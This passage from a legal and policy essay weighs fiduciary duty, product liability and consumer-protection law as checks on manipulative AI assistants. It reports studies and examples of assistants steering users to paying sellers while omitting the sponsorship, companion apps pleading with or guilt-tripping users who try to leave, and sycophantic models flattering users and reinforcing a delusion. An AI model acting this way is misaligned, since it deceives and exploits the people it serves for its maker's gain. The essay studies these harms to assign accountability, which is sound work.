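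According to the Stanford brief, Amazon doesn't tell customers how Alexa for Shopping treats Amazon's own products. The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this, because the favoured sellers were outside sponsors, not the company that ran the assistant.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common steering is in assistants that people actually use. Wu and Salvi and their colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, and Maier and colleagues reused Wu's, so the experiments showed that models will steer users when instructed to, but not whether companies give such instructions. The true rate could be close to zero. A lack of complaints would not prove that, since only 22 per cent of the participants whom the assistant openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. Only an auditor with access to the companies' systems could measure it.

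### Pressure to keep talking

The evidence about emotional pressure is better, because researchers have tested apps that are on the market. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.) In 200 conversations with each app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then announcing that it was leaving.

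Two of the researchers classified the replies and found manipulation in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.AI's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37 per cent. They found none in the replies of the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate people who want to leave.

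The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed they would be hurt if the user left, hinted at something she would miss, or described grabbing her arm. These tactics would affect only some conversations, because users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three sets of real chatbot conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, so the people who use an app most may encounter the tactics most often.

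De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pleaded with them not to leave ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds. The relative increases are large, but even the most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral reply. No one has yet measured the effect of hearing such replies every night for a year.

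The tactics worked partly by making people curious or angry, not by making the conversation more enjoyable. In a sample of those who kept writing, 43 per cent were simply polite to the chatbot, and three-quarters of the whole sample repeated that they wanted to leave. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that it was only giving people more of what they liked.

In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply kept users talking just as effectively after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A new user can be just as easy to hold on to, which is a problem for Lange's account, in which a general-purpose assistant makes its developer a fiduciary only after long, personalised use.

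Companies might avoid these tactics for fear of annoying their customers. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the pleas and the arm-grabbing made participants more inclined to stop using the app and to hold the company liable. The "one more thing" reply, which works best, did not significantly increase either inclination, so customers' reactions give companies the least reason to avoid it.

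### Flattery and judgement

Users have even less reason to object to sycophancy, because it is pleasant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one test, described in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

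Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one adjusted to be less sycophantic. On a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point higher. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the quality of the assistant's replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured only what people intended to do, and the conflicts were fairly minor.

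The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI assistant or decided alone. The assistant was clearly sycophantic and offered 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their first leaning and, in tasks with a correct answer, made them slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom had predicted that the assistant would strengthen people's first leanings.

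These results don't necessarily conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a more candid one. Flattering advice could be better than none and still worse than candid advice. This would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that their assistant did less to move people away from their first leaning when it was more sycophantic. The risk-utility test for design defects compares a product with a safer version of it, so Cheng and colleagues' comparison is more useful to an injured user. The subject probably matters too, since people may find it easier to change their minds about an investment than about who was to blame for a quarrel.

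Users seem to want roughly as much flattery as AI assistants already give them, so a company has little to gain from adding more but may lose approval by removing it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or improve an email with it. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing back on the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most sycophantic version 9 per cent. But the human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic assistant less.

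Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. But only about fifty people used each version for each task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Sycophancy can also make it harder to judge which assistant to rely on. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant relied too much on the more sycophantic chatbot, which "just said my thoughts are right". Another misunderstood the problem and judged the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it kept contradicting the mistake. Participants largely failed to notice that sycophancy had affected their work.

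None of these experiments followed people in serious distress over several months, the situation that many of the lawsuits over suicides and delusions describe. Researchers could hardly expose such people to a flattering assistant on purpose, so the evidence will probably have to come from companies' records.

### Did anyone intend it?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these effects as unintended. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

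OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training change that rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. The company said this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because its other results were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it later promised to change its training methods and system prompts. All of this is OpenAI's own account, but it is plausible because studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain found that people give lower ratings to an assistant that challenges them.

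Manipulation is emergent when the company rewards approval or engagement and the model learns to manipulate people although nobody asked it to. It is intended when someone at the company decides on it, for example by writing a prompt that favours a lender in return for a commission. Under the fiduciary model, the duty of loyalty mainly concerns whose interests the company was serving, so it fits emergent manipulation less easily, although Lange would treat training tied to retention or revenue as a conflict of interest in itself. Under product liability, the test for a design defect depends on whether a safer design was available, regardless of what anyone intended.

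Many cases fall in between. Wu and colleagues asked their models to favour the sponsors, but the models left out the sponsorship without being told to. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companions' pleas came from the companies' instructions, from training or from something else. On apps where users create the characters, the person who wrote a character may have made it clingy.

Emergent manipulation can also become intended. OpenAI may not have wanted a sycophantic model on April 25, but if it had understood the problem and kept the update because people were using ChatGPT more, the sycophancy would have become intentional. Users' transcripts would look the same either way, so a user would need the company's records to tell the difference, especially its system prompts, what it rewarded in training, and what its testers had told it before the launch.

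## Which model restrains manipulation better?

Four examples cover most of the ways an assistant might manipulate its user. In one, from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent pays $450 for an item that another seller offers at $425, because the more expensive seller pays the agent's maker. In another, a companion app makes a user feel guilty when she tries to leave. In the third, an assistant's flattery reinforces a man's delusion until he is hospitalized. In the fourth, an assistant slants its answers about the company that owns it.

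The table shows the likely results under American law. The fiduciary rows apply if the company undertook to act for the user, and the product rows apply if a court would treat the assistant as a product.

| Case | Model | Is there a claim? | Is harm necessary? | Does disclosure or a warning cure it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Fiduciary | Yes, for an undisclosed payment | No | Only with specific, informed consent | The commission, and perhaps the overpayment |
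| | Product | No, the loss is purely financial | Yes | Irrelevant | None |
| Guilt-tripping companion | Fiduciary | Yes, but worth little unless she bought something | No | Hardly | Cancellation and a refund |
| | Product | Only if she becomes ill | Yes | Not if a safer design was available | Damages for the illness |
| Delusion | Fiduciary | Yes for carelessness, less certain for disloyalty | Yes, for damages | Hardly | Damages |
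| | Product | Yes, for a defective design | Yes | Not if a safer design was available | Damages |
| Slanted answers about the owner | Fiduciary | Only if she was relying on the company for a decision | No, but the gain must be traceable | Often | Perhaps a refund |
| | Product | No | Yes | Irrelevant | None |

### The shopping agent in numbers

The buyer set a limit of $500 and got what she asked for, so it isn't obvious that anyone wronged her. In a similar example from Riedl and Desai, a principal sends a human agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The principal pays what she expected, but agency law forbids the agent to keep the $1,000 because the benefit of the bargain belongs to her. By the same reasoning, the buyer could claim the commission by proving that the company undertook to act for her and took a payment she had not agreed to.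 She wouldn't need to prove that the payment changed the agent's choice.

Product liability gives her no remedy because the economic loss rule leaves purely financial losses mainly to contract law, where buyers and sellers can bargain over price and risk. Courts generally don't apply the rule to fiduciary claims, since protecting people's money is one of the main purposes of the duty. A bank can often reverse a card payment if an agent exceeds its instructions, but this agent stayed within them.

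Suppose the agent makes a million such purchases in a year, and the seller pays the company $30 for each. Handling a sale costs the company $6, so it nets $24 per sale. In 400,000 of the sales, another seller offered the same item for $25 less. In the other 600,000, the paying seller was also the cheapest, so the buyers lost nothing.

| Invented figures | Buyer overpaid by $25 | Buyer lost nothing | All sales |
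|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Company's net gain | $9.6 million | $14.4 million | $24 million |
| Product liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Damages for buyers' losses | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Disgorgement | $9.6 million | $14.4 million | $24 million |

If every buyer who overpaid recovered her loss, the company would pay $10 million and keep $14 million. Disgorgement would take all $24 million, mostly because it also covers sales in which nobody lost anything.

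In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Justice Gorsuch illustrated the principle with a Kentucky case about a man who ran tours of a cave that lay partly under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits because about a third of the cave was under his land. The remedy covers only net profits connected to the wrong, so the AI company could deduct the $6 and keep what it earned from unrelated business. The company might argue that a loyal agent would have chosen the same seller in the 600,000 harmless sales. Courts usually reject such arguments in fiduciary cases, as they did when Salmon said that Meinhard would have lost the bidding anyway.

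Some courts would make the company pay more. In *Tarnowski v. Resop*, the buyer of a coin-operated music machine business had cancelled the purchase and recovered $9,500 from the sellers. Caddell's *Tarnowski v. Resop* puts the agent's secret commission at $2,000. LexPlug's *Tarnowski v. Resop* explains that the buyer could still claim that commission from the agent, as well as his losses, including legal fees from the suit against the sellers. Under this approach, the company in the invented example could owe both the $24 million and the $10 million, although other courts might make buyers choose between them.

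A disloyal agent can also lose its ordinary fee. isurv's *Andrew v Ramsay & Co* summarises a 1903 English case in which estate agents took a secret payment from the buyer of their client's property. The judge said that only an honest agent is entitled to any commission. A user who pays $20 a month for a shopping agent might therefore ask for her subscription back, and after two months that refund would exceed a $30 commission.

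The seller could be liable too. In an Illinois decision reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project, the court called a seller's 10 per cent payment to the buyer's agent a bribe. It said the buyer could claim the money from the agent, cancel the sale, or sue the agent and seller together. English law would also help the company's users if it went bankrupt. In *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an agent holds a secret commission on trust for the principal, who can therefore take it ahead of the agent's ordinary creditors.

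All these remedies require the company to be a fiduciary, and the UK Supreme Court rejected a fiduciary claim in a closely comparable case in August 2025. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders without properly disclosing them. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions* reports that the court found no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were pursuing their own commercial interests throughout and had not undertaken to act only for their customers. A customer's trust that the dealer would find a suitable loan did not create the duty. The bribery claims also failed because they required a fiduciary duty.

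An AI company that sells its own goods through an assistant is much like those dealers, while one that promises to search every shop for the best price is more like the agent with the widgets. The duty of loyalty therefore covers hidden steering only when the company has said or done enough to become a fiduciary, so the fiduciary model's expected advantage is less certain than it appears from the calculation.

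### Guilt and undue influence

When the user says goodnight, the companion app pleads with her to stay, and she talks for another half an hour. If the company is her fiduciary, it may have breached its duty of loyalty, which Marks says forbids exploiting emotional reliance. But the company probably earned a few cents at most from the extra time, so disgorgement would be worth almost nothing.

The claim is worth more if she was about to cancel a $100 annual subscription and the pleading persuaded her to renew. Courts can set aside a transaction obtained through undue influence, which is pressure or an abuse of trust that deprives someone of a free choice. In many fiduciary relationships, courts presume undue influence if the stronger party benefits from a transaction that calls for an explanation. The stronger party must then prove that the other person acted freely and knew what she was doing,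 for example by showing that she had independent advice. States differ on what triggers the presumption.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows that a giver can have grounds to reclaim a gift even when nobody cheated her. A woman had given large sums to a religious sisterhood whose rules required her to obey its superior. The English Court of Appeal accepted that she could have reclaimed what remained of the money, because she had been under the superior's influence and had no independent advice. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood before she sued.

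A companion company facing the same presumption would have to explain why its user renewed, and its records of the app pleading with her would make that difficult. The presumption would help the user because she can't otherwise prove why the app said what it did. She may also have a claim without a fiduciary relationship, though she would normally have to prove the pressure herself. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), school officials pressed a teacher who had gone forty hours without sleep to resign. The California court treated an unusual hour, a demand for an immediate decision and the absence of outside advice as signs of excessive persuasion. An app that pleads with a lonely person at two in the morning could show all three signs.

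But the doctrine undoes transactions, so it doesn't help a user who only stayed to talk. Product liability doesn't help her either. Her lawyers could easily show that a safer design was feasible, because De Freitas and colleagues found a companion app that used no such tactics. But product law doesn't compensate for guilt or a lost half-hour of sleep. Warning users that the app may plead with them would hardly help, because a person can know that a plea is a tactic and still feel guilty.

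### The delusion

Suppose the man talked to his assistant every day for four months about secret messages he believed he was receiving, and the assistant agreed with him. He then spent three weeks in hospital, which left him with $60,000 in medical bills and $15,000 in lost wages. He had paid the company $80 in subscription fees. Disgorgement, the fiduciary model's most distinctive remedy, might get him the $80, while a successful product claim could get him the $75,000 and compensation for his suffering.

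Product liability also suits his case because it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company knew about the flattery. In some states, a relative he attacked during the delusion could bring a product claim too, whereas under a fiduciary duty the company would have owed loyalty only to him.

Under Lange's account, tying the training to retention would be disloyal whether or not anyone got hurt. But a court may think a loyalty claim adds nothing once someone has been injured. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), a man with chest pain died of a heart attack after his doctor did not send him for a test. His widow alleged that the doctor's contract with a health insurer rewarded him for ordering fewer outside tests. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed a malpractice claim but not a separate fiduciary claim over the hidden incentive, because both rested on the same medical failure and the same death.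 A judge could likewise treat an AI company's hidden interest in engagement as background to a claim about careless or defective design.

The company can make little use of consent here, because a man in the middle of a delusion can't give informed consent to a conflict of interest. He may also read a warning as part of the conspiracy, so the product rule that a warning generally doesn't excuse an avoidable danger protects him better. He would still have to prove that the assistant's design caused his illness, and if the court considered the assistant a service, he would have to prove negligence. Product liability's expected advantage in cases of severe injury therefore holds up fairly well, though much of it would remain even if the assistant weren't legally a product.

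### Answers about the owner

A user deciding whether to upload her tax returns asks her assistant if the company behind it has ever had a data breach, and the assistant leaves out a serious one. If the company had undertaken to help her manage her finances, it would have a conflict of interest and a duty to tell her about the breach, because it mattered to her decision. She could argue for a refund. Disgorgement of anything more would be difficult, because nobody could say how much of the company's revenue came from one omission.

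The same assistant might also play down the company's lobbying when a student asks for help with an essay. The student has not entrusted any decision to the company, so it probably owes the student no fiduciary duty. The First Amendment also strongly protects a company's opinions about how the government should regulate it. Neither the student nor the woman with the tax returns has an injury that product liability law recognises. Even if thieves later used her data to empty her bank account, the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to her claim.

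False-advertising law may be more useful here. The federal Lanham Act lets a competitor sue over false or misleading advertising that damages its business. A competitor also has the money and motive to test an assistant thousands of times, asking the same question about both companies and changing only the name. However, a court might not regard an answer to a user's question as advertising, and the Act is easier to apply to a false statement than to an omission. A difference in tone could also come from the training data rather than a decision by the owner.

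### Hidden breaches and public lawsuits

Genasci Smith and colleagues think private suits would not hold AI companies accountable for disloyalty, even if Congress gave users the right to sue, because disloyalty is usually hidden and each user's loss is small. American procedure is another obstacle. Before plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, a stage called discovery, a federal judge will dismiss any complaint that doesn't allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. The man in hospital has a transcript and a diagnosis to cite, but the buyer of the $450 item has no facts to allege until someone tells her about the commission.

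A fiduciary must account to its beneficiary for what it received on her behalf, which could help a suspicious user. But she would have to establish the fiduciary relationship before she could demand an accounting, and most users would never become suspicious.

Hidden breaches also weaken disgorgement as a deterrent. A company that has to give up its gain is no worse off than if it had behaved loyally. If it had a one in five chance of being caught, it would pay an average of $4.8 million for a scheme that earned $24 million. The scheme would be unprofitable on average only if a penalty of more than $96 million were added to disgorgement. Courts can sometimes award punitive damages for serious breaches of loyalty, but regulators impose penalties more routinely. In the Schwab case, the penalty was more than twice the disgorgement and interest.

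Critics also call loyalty too vague to enforce. ZwillGen argues that loyalty, unlike accuracy, is hard to audit from outcomes. This seems too pessimistic about commissions, since an auditor with access can test their effect, and a rule against undisclosed payments is about as clear as legal rules get. The criticism is fairer in the companion and owner cases, where someone has to decide when warmth becomes pressure or when a favourable answer becomes a slanted one. But the idea of a design defect is also imprecise, and a company may learn only from a jury that it should have used a different design.

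Even where the duty is clear, consent could leave it with little effect. In the British car cases, one customer's documents said that a commission "may" be paid. The trial judge thought this meant the payment was not secret, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Cooley, the Supreme Court then stressed that a fiduciary needs fully informed consent, which requires disclosure of all material facts. Most vague notices would fail that standard, but it might not protect people who agree to specific ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only if users have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, as well as a real alternative. The user of a shopping agent may never see the options it rejected. Warner's bill avoids the problem by making the duties impossible to waive, as Davis Wright Tremaine note.

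Product liability suits are better at exposing what companies do. Each needs only one badly injured person with a good lawyer, and discovery may reveal engagement targets or ignored test results that would also prove disloyalty. Because one model serves millions of people, a change the company makes to avoid another suit also protects users who never sued.

A damages award may not lead a company to redesign its assistant, because it doesn't order any change. If a less flattering assistant would cost the company $40 million a year in lost subscriptions and the injuries cost $10 million in settlements, the company might prefer to settle. A settlement can also keep the documents out of public view. For a small repeated harm, such as an assistant pleading with users to keep talking when they want to sleep, there may never be a suitable plaintiff.

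### Is consumer protection law a better answer?

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company is a fiduciary or that its assistant is a product. It can demand the company's records before it sues, so it doesn't depend on users discovering the violation.

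This suits the shopping agent well. Hiding the commission is arguably deceptive, and under the FTC's unfairness test, a small loss to many people can add up to a substantial injury. As Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, the FTC's Endorsement Guides already call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. But the FTC's AI cases from 2024 concerned exaggerated marketing. DoNotPay, for instance, had overstated what its "AI lawyer" could do. Whether the FTC will treat an agent's hidden incentives as unfair remains unclear.

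In the companion case, the result again depends on money. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But the FTC has acted against companies that obstruct people who want to leave. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. A companion that pleads with a user who is trying to cancel looks similar. The FTC could also pursue false claims about an assistant's safety or about its owner's data breaches, but the man in hospital would normally need his own lawsuit to recover his full losses.

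American consumer law has a serious weakness in its remedies. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not use its usual court procedure to make companies give up money. Its other ways to get refunds are slower and more limited, and it can generally seek civil penalties only when a company has broken a specific rule or order. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Many state laws let them sue, but often only if they have lost money, which would exclude the 600,000 buyers who didn't overpay.

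The British car loans are the best evidence that unfairness law can succeed where fiduciary law fails. One customer, Mr Johnson, lost his fiduciary claim but won under a consumer credit statute that lets courts correct unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. The court relied mainly on the size of the undisclosed commission, £1,650.95, and on the hidden commercial tie between dealer and lender. It awarded him the whole commission, which is much the same remedy as the victim of a disloyal agent would get, although the dealer owed him no duty of loyalty.

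Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then designed a compensation scheme for the whole industry. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) says the scheme covers 12.1 million agreements and would pay an average of about £830 on each. If three-quarters of eligible customers claimed, lenders would pay £7.5 billion. Customers don't have to hire a lawyer, and lenders must contact many who have never complained.

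For most customers, the scheme pays the average of the commission and the estimated loss, a compromise between disgorgement and damages. It generally excludes commissions of £150 or less on newer loans, because the FCA thinks sums that small are unlikely to have influenced the broker. In some circumstances, lenders can also avoid paying by proving the customer lost nothing. Under similar rules, none of the million buyers in the invented example would get anything, because the commission was only $30. That threshold makes sense for a human broker arranging one loan at a time, but a company that can earn $30 on each of a million sales has plenty of reason to adjust its agent.

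The scheme is also slow. Some of the loans date from 2007, and in May 2026, when the FCA was ready to carry out the plan, it announced that lenders had brought a legal challenge. A tribunal suspended parts of the plan in July. *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027, and that lenders do not have to pay before it ends.

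### Can one company owe both duties?

Neither model prevents a company from owing both duties. In traditional professions, the duties usually fall on different people. ZwillGen describes a doctor or financial adviser who owes the client loyalty, and a toolmaker who is liable for defects. A company that sells its AI assistant directly to the public as an adviser is both adviser and toolmaker. It could owe every user a reasonably safe design, and also owe loyalty to the users it has undertaken to act for.

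American procedural rules let claimants plead both product liability and breach of fiduciary duty, even if the two theories are inconsistent. This would help a user whose assistant encouraged her despair and also sold her an expensive loan, because the product claim could cover her injury and the fiduciary claim could cover her financial loss. Documents obtained for one claim might also help prove the other.

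But the arguments can undercut each other. A plaintiff bringing a product claim emphasises that everyone received the same mass-produced design, while one bringing a fact-based fiduciary claim emphasises what the assistant told her and how she came to rely on it. The more personal the relationship, the more the assistant resembles a service rather than a product. A class action also becomes harder to bring, since a court will usually certify one for damages only if the questions users share outweigh the individual ones. A million buyers who had different conversations may each have a good claim to $24 but no practical way to bring it. Their lawyers would do better to rely on an advertisement that promised everyone the best price.

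Treating the assistant as a product can weaken the claim of a user who has lost only money, because the economic loss rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial loss. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), a building's owners' association sued its insurance broker, and Florida's highest court held that the rule applies only in product liability cases. A Florida user who overpaid for a loan would therefore want the court to treat the company as an adviser, while the man with the delusion would want it to treat the assistant as a product.

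A company's efforts to comply with one model can affect its liability under the other. A prominent warning not to rely on the assistant might weaken a failure-to-warn claim and make it harder to show that the company undertook to act on anyone's behalf. Monitoring conversations for signs of delusion could make the product safer, but it would give the company more intimate information to exploit and so make a strong duty of loyalty more important.

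ZwillGen also considers combining the models by expanding the definition of a defect to include foreseeably disloyal design. It doubts this would fully replace fiduciary duty, because product rules are better at stopping companies from injuring users than from betraying them. The AI LEAD Act would partly combine the models, since the U.S. Congress text counts financial injury as harm. A more recent Senate proposal would also make developers liable for financial harm and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

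The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue, generally within four years, according to the National Law Review. The attorneys general could therefore act on losses too small for any single user to pursue. In the invented example, they might recover the $10 million that buyers overpaid if they could prove the agent's design was defective. The company would keep the rest of its gain, because the Act still requires harm.
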